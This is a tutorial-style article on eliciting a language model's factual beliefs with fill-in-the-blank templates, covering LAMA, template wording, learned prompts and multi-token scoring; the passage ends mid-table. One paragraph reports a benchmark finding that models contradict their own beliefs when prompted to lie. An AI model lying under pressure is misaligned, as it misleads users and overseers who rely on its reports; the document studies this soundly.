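# Eliciting a language model's beliefs with fill-in-the-blank sentences

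## Filling a blank as a way of asking what a model believes

Fill-in-the-blank probing is a way to find out which factual statements a language model treats as true. A tester writes a fact as a sentence, removes one word and has the model fill the blank. If the model's top choice for "Dante was born in [MASK]." is "Florence", that is some evidence that it treats Florence as Dante's birthplace. The strength of this evidence depends on what the model computes when it fills a blank.

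### Tokens, probabilities and two kinds of model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is its fixed list of tokens. BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which dominates the early research on this method, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. Models differ in how they split words. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) points out that the version of BERT that ignores capitals has "togo" as a single token, while the version that keeps them builds "Togo" from "To" and "go".

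For a given position in a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $V$ is the vocabulary. The result is a probability distribution in which every token has a probability above zero and the probabilities add up to 1. In the Dante sentence, "Florence" and "Rome" each get some probability, and "bicycle" gets a tiny amount. Sorting the tokens by probability gives a ranked list of answers. Some token will always come first, even if the model has no information about Dante.

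Models differ in what they use as context. An autoregressive model learns to predict each token from the text before it, so the probability of a whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A masked model learns to restore hidden words, and it uses the text on both sides:

$$p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, w_{i+1}, \dots, w_N)$$

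Masked and autoregressive models differ when the sentence continues past the blank. Given "Dante was born in [MASK] in the year 1265.", a masked model such as BERT can use the year to infer that the blank should be filled with a place. An autoregressive model reading from the left predicts from only "Dante was born in", so "1265" would be a good next token.

The facts usually come from databases such as Wikidata, the collaborative database that accompanies Wikipedia. These databases store each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). A template turns the triples for one relation into sentences. It has a place for the subject and a blank for the object, so one template for "born in" works for Dante, Petrarch and everyone else in the database.

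### The LAMA probe

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, introduced a test called LAMA ("LAnguage Model Analysis") to find out whether a language model could stand in for a database of facts. Building such a database from text takes several programs run in sequence, each with its own errors, whereas a trained model can be queried with a single sentence containing a gap. LAMA became the standard test. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), in *Give Me the Facts!*, counted 44 datasets proposed or used for factual probing and called LAMA the most prominent of those covering general knowledge.

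LAMA draws on four sources. Google-RE, a collection of facts extracted by hand from Wikipedia, supplies places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx supplies 41 relations from Wikidata, with at most 1,000 facts for each. ConceptNet supplies common-sense facts such as "Ravens can fly". SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, supplies 305 questions, which the researchers rewrote as statements with a blank. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ____". The researchers also wrote one template by hand for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx.

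Petroni and colleagues admitted only objects that consist of a single token. Producing several tokens in a row requires extra settings, such as how to weigh long answers against short ones, which they feared would obscure what they wanted to measure. Wiland and colleagues checked the names of 194 United Nations member countries and found that this rule would exclude 32% of them for the version of BERT that keeps capitals, and 88% for RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. To compare models fairly, Petroni and colleagues also had every model rank the same set of about 21,000 candidate tokens, which all the vocabularies shared.

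The score is P@k, "precision at k". A fact scores 1 if its recorded object is among the model's k most probable answers, and 0 otherwise. P@k for a relation is the share of its facts that score 1, and the overall score is the average over relations. P@1 counts a fact only if the recorded object ranks first, while P@10 counts it if the object is in the top ten.

On T-REx, the larger version of BERT reached a P@1 of 32.3%. It scored 74.5% on relations that pair each subject with one object and each object with one subject, such as "capital of", and 24.3% on relations with several correct objects. On birthplaces from Google-RE, the relation in the Dante example, it scored 16.1%. On T-REx, BERT ranked the correct object among the top ten in about 60% of cases and among the top hundred in about 80%. A random ordering of 21,000 tokens would put the right one in the top hundred about once in 200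 tries, so the model had clearly learned something. A stronger baseline than chance is a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common object for the relation. Petroni and colleagues calculated that this rule gets 22.0% on T-REx, about ten points below BERT's P@1.

Those results are for models from 2018 and 2019. The newest comparable figures come from *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026), which used the BEAR test of Wiland and colleagues. BEAR inserts each of a short list of possible objects into the sentence and checks which complete sentence the model finds most probable. This works for both masked and autoregressive models and allows objects of any length. BERT-large chose the right object 19.3% of the time, and ModernBERT-large, a newer masked model, 22.0%. Two larger autoregressive models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7b, reached 62.2% and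 62.4%. Wiland and colleagues calculate that random choice gets 4.7%. The difference between 32.3% on the earlier test and 19.3% on BEAR does not show a decline, because the tests pose different tasks and BEAR balances its answers so that a model gains nothing by favouring one of them. Most of the gap between the masked and autoregressive models on BEAR seems to come from scale, since Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small autoregressive model, scores 21.6%, about the same as ModernBERT-large.

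### True, produced, believed

Petroni and colleagues defined a model as knowing a fact, such as (Dante, born in, Florence), if it can correctly predict the missing object in a sentence that expresses the fact. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *Defining Knowledge*. The statement counts as true because it comes from a database and as believed because the model predicted it, and a true belief counts as knowledge. They add that under this protocol the model needs to succeed with only one wording of the sentence.

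The step from "predicted" to "believed" is the weak one, so it helps to define belief. Fierro and colleagues start from a minimal definition, on which a model believes a statement if it assigns the statement high confidence relative to the alternatives. The comparison matters because a model can give a fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence. Whether a belief must also meet other conditions, such as fitting with the model's other answers, is disputed. On every account of knowledge that they treat as belief plus something else, the belief must at least be true. Their example is Mary, who believes that the capital of Germany is Hamburg and so has a belief but not knowledge. Philosophers have argued since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper over whether even a justified true belief is always knowledge (*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, 2026), but a tester who is studying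 beliefs doesn't need to settle that. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues also separated belief from knowledge in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021). They chose the word "belief" because they wanted to study the beliefs *of* a model rather than the knowledge that a human reader might find *in* it.

With belief separated from truth, a false answer can be just as revealing as a correct one. Petroni and colleagues print BERT's top five answers for a sample of sentences, with the logarithm of each probability. For "Sodium sulfide consists of" the leading answer is "water", with a probability of about 30% if the logarithms are natural ones. "Sulfur" follows at 18% and "sodium", the recorded object, at 8%. P@1 registers a plain failure. For somebody who wants to know what BERT believes, "water" is a lead worth following up: if the same answer kept coming back under other wordings, BERT would hold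 a false belief about sodium sulfide. (P@1 would also have scored "sulfur" as a failure, and "sulfur" is right.)

Larger, more recent models also give false answers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examines 100 million statements that earlier researchers drew out of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, by asking it for triples about one subject after another. The paper aptly hedges by calling these statements "facts (or beliefs)". A second model checked samples of them against web search results and judged about 75% true, a further 5.5% merely plausible, and the rest, roughly a fifth, false. Some of the false statements may be settled beliefs and others may be made up on the spot, but counting errors doesn't show which are which.

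Correct answers have the same problem. One of the successes on Petroni and colleagues' page is "Bailey Peninsula is located in", which BERT completes with "Antarctica". But Wiland and colleagues found that "Antarctica" is the recorded object for 72% of LAMA's facts about continents, so a model that always answered "Antarctica" would get 72% of them right without having any view about Bailey Peninsula. *CLADE* (2026), a paper on answering questions from incomplete evidence, offered a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, five diseases and measured which one it rated the most likely use of a drug. On facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not mention, the model picked the right disease 25.1% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. If the model either knows a fact or guesses evenly among the options, it knew (0.251 − 0.200) / (1 − 0.200), or about 6.4%, of these facts, and about three-quarters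 of its correct picks were luck. That assumption is too simple, so these figures are only rough estimates.

Producing a word is different from vouching for it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) take up a puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Nobody can sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet a pupil who reads "It is raining" off a worksheet can sensibly add that she doesn't believe it, because reading aloud only requires her to say what is printed. Filling a blank seems closer to reading from the worksheet. BERT learned to restore hidden words in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, so its top answer is first of all a prediction of what a text would say. That prediction is evidence of belief to the extent that it reflects a stable view of Dante and not just common patterns of wording.

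When pressured, a model may also say things it does not believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes accuracy, or whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty. (The name does not refer to a masked word.) According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the test first elicits what the model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief when a prompt pushes it to lie. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. A method that takes every output at face value would record some of those lies as beliefs.

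### Three verdicts, and what a ranked list leaves open

The aim of the procedure is a verdict on one statement for one model. There are three:

- **Believed**: the model holds the statement true.
- **Disbelieved**: the model holds the statement false. This takes positive evidence against the statement, and a mere lack of support is not enough.
- **Undecided**: the model has no settled view, perhaps because it has no information about the subject, perhaps because its answers change with the wording.

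None of these verdicts depends on whether the sentence is true. "Dante was born in Rome" can get the verdict "believed" if the model is wrong about where Dante was born.

The running example is an invented model, and any figures for it are also invented. It can fill blanks like BERT and answer questions like a chat assistant, so a tester can ask it about the same fact in both ways. To test the statement "Dante was born in Florence," the tester enters "Dante was born in [MASK]." and gets back a ranked list of words for the blank.

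Some word always comes first in a model's list of answers, even if its probability is tiny. When Petroni and colleagues gave BERT "Hamburg Airport is named after", the first answer was "Hess", with a probability of roughly one in a thousand, and it would be strange to say that BERT therefore had a belief about Hess. First place can also be nearly a tie. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT's list begins with "Rome" and "Florence", both at about 17%, with "Naples" just behind. Florence is the recorded birthplace, so the P@1 result depends on a difference too small to show in the printed figures. A tester therefore needs a rule for how far ahead an answer must be, or how far down the list it may be, to count. The probabilities are a poor guide unless somebody has checked them, since Kissling and colleagues found most models overconfident, especially masked models.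 Even a clear lead may have nothing to do with the subject of the sentence. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT could have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) still lists such co-occurrence, along with prompt biases and dataset quirks, among the shortcuts that can be mistaken for stored facts.

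A low rank for "Florence" doesn't show that the model disbelieves the statement. The list ranks words that could fill the blank and has no entry for "this statement is false". Other words can rank above the answer without contradicting it. For example, BERT's answers for "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in" are, in order, "Manila", "Philippines", "February" and "December". Places and months compete for the same blank, so a high rank for "February" isn't evidence against "Philippines". Spelling can also lower an answer's rank. For the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, BERT ranked "Labour" first and "Labor", the recorded answer, fifth.

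A flat list, in which many words share the probability and none stands out, also doesn't necessarily mean that the model is undecided. The invented model might spread its probability over "Florence", "Italy", "Tuscany" and "1265" because they all fit the sentence, and still immediately answer "Florence" when asked which city Dante was born in.

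## Turning a relational fact into a sentence with a blank

"Dante was born in [MASK]." accepts a city, a region, a country or a year, because "born in" is looser than the database relation, place of birth. Whoever writes a template has to narrow the blank to the kind of answer the relation takes, in wording that the model can handle. A bad template produces wrong answers that look the same as those the model gives when it doesn't know the fact.

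### Wording, grammar and tense

Changing the verb can be enough to change the top answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, gave BERT the sentence "DirectX is developed by [MASK]", about a Microsoft product. BERT ranked "Intel" first, with a probability of about 35% (if the printed logarithms are natural ones), and "Microsoft" second, with 11%. With "created by" instead of "developed by", "Microsoft" came first because Intel's probability dropped to 10%, while Microsoft's was still about 11%. Only the second template is scored as correct, even though BERT gave the right answer about the same probability in both.

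Other templates fail on grammar. LAMA's template for religion is "[X] is affiliated with the [MASK] religion", where [X] stands for the subject. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) point out in *How to Query Language Models?* that this wording invites an adjective such as "Christian" or "Islamic", while the answer key holds the nouns "Christianity" and "Islam". BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, got 0.6% of these facts right, according to the results by relation in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021). With LAMA's template for citizenship, "[X] is [MASK] citizen", the score was 0.0% on 966 facts. For Jens Evensen, a Norwegian, BERT answered "Danish", which is wrong but is an adjective, as the template requires. With "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]", the score was 41.5%.

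The template that scores highest at drawing out the recorded object isn't always the right one for testing a belief, because it may state a different fact from the one in the triple. Jiang and colleagues gained 60 percentage points on religion with "[X] who converted to [MASK]", and 4.6 points on place of death by replacing "[X] died in [MASK]" with "[X] died at his home in [MASK]". But many people never converted to their religion, and many die away from home.

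The tense of the sentence can also affect the model's answer. Jiang and colleagues gained 10 points on country of origin by changing "was created in" to "is created in". *BERTese* (Haviv, Berant and Globerson, 2021) reports a similar case, in which BERT named the wrong network for "Will & Grace was originally aired on [MASK]" and the right one after "was" became "is". The second sentence is odd English, but it expresses the same fact. For a relation such as employer, changing the tense would change the fact, since someone's current employer may not be the one she had in 2015. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using only facts that do not change over time.

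Newer models are still sensitive to phrasing, though the closest recent evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only the wrong options in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Accuracy fell by 12 to 13% for models with one to eight billion parameters, and the paper reports the same behaviour in frontier models.

### Where the blank goes and what can fill it

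A masked model can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, but an autoregressive model needs the blank at the end. *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a dataset of factual changes for testing autoregressive models, therefore uses sentences like "The capital of France is ____". Putting the blank at the end is good practice for masked models too. When Jiang and colleagues put it first, in "[MASK] released the DirectX", BERT ranked "Microsoft" first but "They" and "It" next, because a pronoun can open almost any sentence.

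The words just before the blank can state what type of answer the tester wants. Haviv and colleagues suggest that a model that misses "Florence" after "Dante was born in" might still produce it after "Dante was born in the city of". *Dissecting Paraphrases* (2024) examines such additions across many relations, distinguishing range information, which gives the object's type (Florence is a city), from domain information, which gives the subject's type (Dante is a person). Range information could raise performance more, but domain information helped more reliably across sentence structures. Full clauses also gave more consistent recall than appositions, phrases set beside a noun, as in "Dante, the poet".

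If a template doesn't specify the type of answer expected, a correct answer can be recorded as an error. LAMA's template for continents is "[X] is located in [MASK]". Zhong and colleagues give an example in which BERT answers "Wales" for the mountain Snowdon, which is true, but the expected answer is "Europe". Adding "the continent of" before the blank would rule out "Wales". But a type word is only safe if it fits every object of the relation. In a template for birthplaces, "the city of" works for Dante but would be wrong for somebody born in a village.

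### Names, direction and the number of right answers

The tester also has to choose a name for the subject. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) changed only the subject's name in each question, using the alternative titles that redirect readers to the same Wikipedia article. For the occupation of David Guetta, the language model Pythia-12B output "DJ", but for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, it output "actor". Sometimes the official name gave the worse result. The same model got a sportsman's sport wrong under "José García Castro" and right under "Pepillo II". In a preliminary test of Pythia-12B, 23.7% of name pairs led to inconsistent answers.

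The main test covered 13 models and 14,672 facts. Spelling changes, such as a missing accent or full stop, reduced consistency the least. Alternative names and abbreviations reduced it more, and initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Larger models tended to be more consistent, but none was perfectly consistent. These results probably understate the problem for a study of beliefs, because Nishida and colleagues count a pair of answers as consistent if both are wrong, even if they differ. A name can also make a model appear to know a fact it doesn't, as when the model guesses a birthplace from how the name sounds.

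A tester can also read a triple backwards, from object to subject. Autoregressive models often fail at this, a failure known as the reversal curse. In an example from Calderon and colleagues, a model can answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but cannot answer which famous band played its first gig there. Researchers explain the failure in different ways:

- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) blames the order of words in the training text. In its controlled experiments, training on both orders nearly removed the gap, so the models did not seem to misunderstand inverse relations.
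- Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained to restore hidden words, which cope better with reversal. The internal evidence suggested that even these models store the two directions as separate entries.
- Calderon and colleagues found that models were worse at answering reverse questions than direct ones, but no worse at recognising the answer in a multiple-choice list. They conclude that the model has stored the fact and fails to recall it.

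On any of these accounts, failing the backward question is weak evidence that a model doesn't believe the forward statement. Calderon and colleagues, however, set a stricter standard for knowledge, under which a model must answer in both directions. That standard only makes sense if the backward question has a definite answer, and "[MASK] was born in Florence" has many. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) makes the related point that swapping the two names does not always give a valid inverse, so the template has to express the proper inverse relation.

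Relations also differ in how many objects are correct. A person has only one place of birth, but a country can share borders with several others. With LAMA's handwritten templates, BERT-base scored 73.8% on "capital of", 13.7% on shared borders and 2.8% on diplomatic relations. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counts only one object per fact as correct, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. Honduras borders Guatemala, El Salvador and Nicaragua, but the answer "Nicaragua" is marked wrong if the triple names Guatemala. For such a relation, the tester needs the full list of correct objects and a template that doesn't imply there is only one, such as "One country that borders Honduras is [MASK]."

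### Example sentences before the blank

Instead of describing the answer type, a tester can demonstrate it. Adolphs and colleagues placed complete sentences about other subjects in front of the sentence with the blank. Their clearest case is Rodmarton, a village in South West England:

| Example sentence given first | BERT-large's first two answers to "Rodmarton is a" |
|---|---|
| None | farmer (3.9%), businessman (2.5%) |
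| "M.S.I. Airport is a airport." | town (16.9%), village (14.7%) |
| "Nantmor is a village." | village (75.5%), hamlet (16.0%) |

The jump to 75.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the example sentence contains the word "village", which BERT may just be repeating. The airport sentence is better evidence because it contains neither "town" nor "village". But Adolphs and colleagues go too far when they write that it proves BERT knows what type of thing Rodmarton is, because once the text is about places, the English ending "-ton" is enough to suggest a town or a village.

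The full test used LAMA. The examples were either random facts from the same relation or "close" ones, whose subjects BERT-base represents with vectors similar to that of the subject in question. These are the P@1 scores for BERT-large, in percent:

| Facts | No examples | 3 random | 10 random | 10 close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 32.5 | 37.3 | 42.1 | 44.8 |
| ConceptNet | 19.5 | 19.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
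| Google-RE | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Google-RE, birthplaces only | 16.1 | 8.9 | 11.5 | 11.0 |

On T-REx, ten close examples added 12.3 points, the paper's headline 37.8% relative improvement. The gains were largest where the template was ambiguous or misleading. Five examples added 70.0 points on religion, where they showed that the blank takes a noun, and 55.8 on continents. On "capital of", where the template was already clear, five examples lowered the score by 8.6 points.

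Some of the gain may come from BERT repeating a word in the examples, rather than from a clearer question. Most of LAMA's continent facts have "Antarctica" as their object, so examples drawn from them will usually contain that word, and repeating it will usually be correct.

The example sentences made BERT perform worse on Google-RE. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT was already guessing birthplaces from the sound of people's names, and that the examples interfered with those guesses. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to use example sentences with BERT for the Dante statement, which is about a birthplace.

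*Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* (2024) replaces the worded template with many subject-object pairs and leaves the model to infer the relation. This method recovered more facts than prompts that name the relation. The examples still have to be chosen carefully because they can reveal which answers are common.

### Mined, rewritten and learned templates

Several groups have automated the search for a good template. To build a collection called LPAQA, Jiang and colleagues mined templates from Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact, keeping either the words between them or the phrase that links them grammatically. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives "[X] was born in [Y]", where [Y] marks the object. They also paraphrased existing templates by translating them into German and back. They then scored each candidate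 on a separate set of training facts and picked the best. On T-REx, the best single template per relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%.

Haviv and colleagues trained one copy of BERT to rewrite each sentence before a second, unchanged copy filled in the blank. They rewarded the rewriter when the second copy answered correctly, and penalized it for output that strayed from real tokens or didn't contain exactly one blank. BERT-base's score rose from 31.1% to 38.3%. Some rewrites make sense, such as replacing "airfield" with the more common word "airport". Another replaced the start of the name Lubka Kolessa with a separator token, and BERT then named her instrument correctly. That answer is poor evidence of a belief about Kolessa, because it improved when her name was damaged.

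*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) drops the requirement that prompts be readable English. It puts five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the blank, then replaces them one at a time with tokens likely to raise the probability of the correct objects in a training set. It finds these tokens using the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output. For the kind of music a person plays, one resulting prompt was "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto [MASK]." P@1 rose to 43.3%.

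Zhong and colleagues went a step further with OptiPrompt, which doesn't use words at all. A model turns every token into a vector before processing it, and OptiPrompt learns such vectors directly:

$$t_r = [X]\,[V]_1\,[V]_2 \dots [V]_m\,[\text{MASK}]$$

The model's own parameters stay fixed while training adjusts the vectors $[V]_i$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P([\text{MASK}]=o_j \mid t_r(s_j))$$

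Here $n$ is the number of training facts for relation $r$, $s_j$ and $o_j$ are the subject and object of fact $j$, and $t_r(s_j)$ is the template with that subject filled in. The quantity is low when the correct objects get high probabilities. The best version, which starts from the vectors of the handwritten template, reached 48.6%.

A simpler option now is to have a chat model draft the templates. *WikiFactDiff* used ChatGPT to write ten English versions of each sampled triple, then turned them into templates by removing the subject and object.

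### How a learned template can supply the answer

Researchers had treated all these scores as lower bounds on what BERT has stored, because they reasoned that a better template can only reveal more. That assumes the template adds no facts of its own. Zhong and colleagues used several controls to show that training a template can break this assumption even when the training set contains none of the test facts. The problem is easy to miss, because learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't reveal where John Donne was born.

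They first predicted the test facts from the training set, without a language model. Always guessing the relation's most common object was right 17.3% of the time. A naive Bayes classifier, which also counts how often each word in a subject's name occurs with each object, was right 24.6% of the time. It learned, for instance, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

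To check whether templates could pick up these patterns, they then ran the template search on a network with BERT's architecture but random parameters. Such a network contains no facts, so any correct answers must come from the training set. AutoPrompt got none right, but OptiPrompt got about 20%, mostly by producing the most common object every time. When they randomised only the token vectors and kept the rest of BERT, both methods found templates that gave some correct answers.

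Finally, they split LAMA in two. A fact counted as easy if the naive Bayes classifier could predict it, or if a partly or wholly randomised BERT could do so after training on the training set. The remaining facts counted as hard. The table shows P@1 for BERT-base, in percent, with each method's template for citizenship:

| Method | Template for citizenship | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
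| Handwritten | [X] is [MASK] citizen | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| LPAQA | [X] is a citizen of [MASK] | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | [X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK] | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | [X] with learned vectors around [MASK] | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the handwritten templates on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. For musical instruments, its template nearly always produced "piano", so it scored 87.7% on easy facts and 0.8% on hard ones, compared with 7.5% on hard ones for the handwritten template. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on hard facts is better evidence that it retrieves facts stored in BERT. This evidence is not conclusive, because some hard facts may be predictable in ways the controls missed, and BERT may have stored some of the easy ones.

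Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and the training objects from their templates, but AutoPrompt's template for positions held still contains "consecrated", and BERT predicted "bishop" for every subject. Even a readable template can have this effect. With "[X] has the position of [MASK]", BERT predicted "bishop" 9.5% of the time. With LPAQA's version, which inserts "a" before the blank, it predicted "bishop" 50.9% of the time, although only 27.3% of the recorded answers are "bishop".

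For place of birth, none of the automatic methods improved on the handwritten prompt "[X] was born in [MASK]", which scored 21.1%. LPAQA also scored 21.1%, OptiPrompt 20.6% and AutoPrompt 19.5%.

### Rules for writing and checking a template

A handwritten sentence is therefore the best starting point for testing a belief. It states a definite fact, and anyone can read it and see what it states. These rules cover the failures above:

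1. Write down the full question first, including the type of answer, such as "In which city was Dante born?" Then write a sentence that states the same fact and no more. "Dante was born in the city of [MASK]." meets this rule more closely than "Dante was born in [MASK].", and it is worth running both.
2. Put the blank last, so that the same sentence works for masked and autoregressive models.
3. Insert several recorded objects and read the results aloud. "Norway citizen" and "the Christianity religion" fail at once.
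4. Check that the tense fits the date of the fact, and find out whether the relation is single-valued. If it isn't, collect all the correct objects.
5. Use the subject's commonest unambiguous name, and list the other names of both subject and object. Try the subject's other names in the template, and accept the object's other names as answers.
6. Run the template on twenty or so other subjects and read the top ten answers for each. If years or pronouns fill a list that should hold cities, reword the template. If one answer comes first far more often than it occurs in the records, the template is probably favouring it.
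7. If example sentences or a learned template seem necessary, keep the statement under test out of the examples and the training set. Run the handwritten version as well, and repeat any template search on a randomised model.
8. Settle on the wording before running it on the statement under test. A tester who keeps rewording until "Florence" comes first has put the answer in by hand, much as AutoPrompt did with "bishop".

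## Getting a ranked list of answers from each kind of model

A masked model turns a template into a ranked list in a single pass. The tester enters "Dante was born in [MASK].", applies softmax to the model's scores at the blank and sorts the vocabulary by probability. The LAMA results for BERT all come from this calculation. One blank holds exactly one token, so if the vocabulary splits a city's name into two tokens, that city can't appear on the list, however strongly the model associates it with Dante.

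### Answers longer than one token

The obvious remedy is to supply more blanks. Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *X-FACTR*, tried this on facts in 23 languages, because more than three-quarters of the facts in Wikidata involve names that are several tokens long. They had to decide how many blanks to supply and in what order to fill them.

They illustrate the orders with "Barack Obama is a [MASK] [MASK] [MASK] by profession":

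- **All at once** gives "United of president", because the model chooses each word without knowing what will go in the other two blanks.
- **Left to right** gives "United State President", where each choice takes account of the words before it.
- **Most confident first** gives "minister of cabinet". The model fills the last blank first, then the first blank, and the middle one last.

After any of these, the model can go back over its answer and replace tokens until nothing changes.

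To choose the number of blanks, Jiang and colleagues had the model fill one blank, then two, and so on up to five for English. They kept the version with the highest total confidence:

$$v(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \log c_k$$

Here $m$ is the number of blanks and $c_k$ is the probability of the $k$-th token chosen. Since every probability is below 1, every logarithm is negative, and each extra blank lowers the total. The sum therefore tends to favour short answers. Dividing it by $m$ removes that penalty, but it made the results worse. These are the scores of a multilingual BERT on the English facts, in percent:

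| Method | All facts | One-token objects | Longer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All blanks at once | 13.6 | 22.4 | 5.6 |
| Most confident first, then revised | 13.7 | 19.4 | 7.5 |
| The same, dividing by length | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| The same, with beam search | 10.8 | 9.3 | 11.1 |

Beam search keeps several partial answers as it fills in the blanks. Compared with filling all blanks at once, it doubled the score on longer objects but more than halved the score on one-token objects. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in", filling all blanks at once gave "Spanish", while beam search gave "his own words", which is grammatical but doesn't name a language.

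Supplying the correct number of blanks raised accuracy by 75% on average across languages. A tester studying beliefs should be wary of doing this, because it reveals the length of the recorded answer. Even with this hint, accuracy stayed below 20%. About 22% of the English errors that the researchers examined repeated part of the subject, as in "Malin Reuterwall plays with the Reuterwall team". Another 18% were uninformative, as in "Switzerland is named after him". A tester should not record either kind of error as a false belief.

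The masked model in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) uses one blank for a whole word and adds up the probabilities of all the ways to build that word from smaller pieces. This removes the need to guess how many tokens the word contains, though a name of several words would still need several blanks.

### Masked diffusion models

Some newer masked models are much larger than BERT-large, which has 335 million parameters. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, which are masked diffusion language models, have about eight and seven billion. Training picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 for each text, hides each token with that probability, and has the model restore the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Because the rate is sometimes close to 1, the model learns to predict tokens from very little visible text, and it can write a text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps.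 A tester can put text on both sides of the gap, as with BERT, and the model has had far more training in filling several blanks at once.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, investigated where such a model looks up a fact. They gave LLaDA a sentence with the object hidden, then hid the subject as well, so that the model lost the information it needed. Next they copied internal vectors from the first run into the second, at chosen positions and layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back:

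$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

IE stands for indirect effect. A value of 1 means the copied vectors fully recover the answer, and 0 means they contribute nothing.

Restoring the first nine layers at the subject's position gave 0.94. Attention layers carry information between positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. The first attention layer alone gave 0.24, the next eight feed-forward layers alone gave 0.78, and the two together gave 0.94. The first attention layer kept 84% of its effect when the subject's position could attend only to the words of the relation. So the model first mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's position, then uses the result to look up the fact. An autoregressive model can't do this with "Dante was born in", because "Dante" comes before the words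 that state the relation. It selects the relation later, at the end of the prompt. The same tracing gave similar results for Dream.

The lookup therefore depends on wording and direction. Guo and colleagues tested this by editing facts in the models' parameters. When they edited LLaDA to produce a new object in the forward direction only, it scored 22.5% on reverse questions, compared with 22.4% with no edit. The score rose to 42.0% when they also edited the reverse direction, and to 63.2% when the edit covered versions with some of the relation's words hidden. A model that reads both sides of a blank therefore won't necessarily answer the forward and backward questions from a single stored fact. The study concerns how these models find facts, not how many they hold, so its figures can't be compared with BERT's P@1.

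### Next tokens from an autoregressive model

An autoregressive model uses only the text before the blank, so the blank must come last for direct prediction. The distribution over the next token then ranks the possible answers, as the softmax at BERT's blank does.

A model's likely next tokens may not be answers, or may be only parts of answers. If the tester wants the city where Dante died, the next token after "Dante died in" might be "exile", "1321" or "the", none of which names a city. It might also be "Raven", the first part of the correct answer, "Ravenna". To compare "Ravenna" with a one-token answer such as "Rome", the tester has to combine the probabilities of its tokens.

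### Scoring the completed sentence

The usual solution is to insert each possible answer and compare the completed sentences. For an autoregressive model, the log-likelihood of a sentence $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\log P(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|x|} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose that the invented model splits "Ravenna" into "Raven" and "na", splits "Verona" into "Ver" and "ona", and keeps "Rome" whole. The words "Dante died in" contribute the same amount to all three sentences, so they can be left out, as can the full stop if its probability is about the same each time. All the probabilities in this table are invented:

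| Ending | Token probabilities | Product | Sum of logs | Mean of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravenna | 0.10 × 0.90 | 0.090 | −2.41 | −1.20 |
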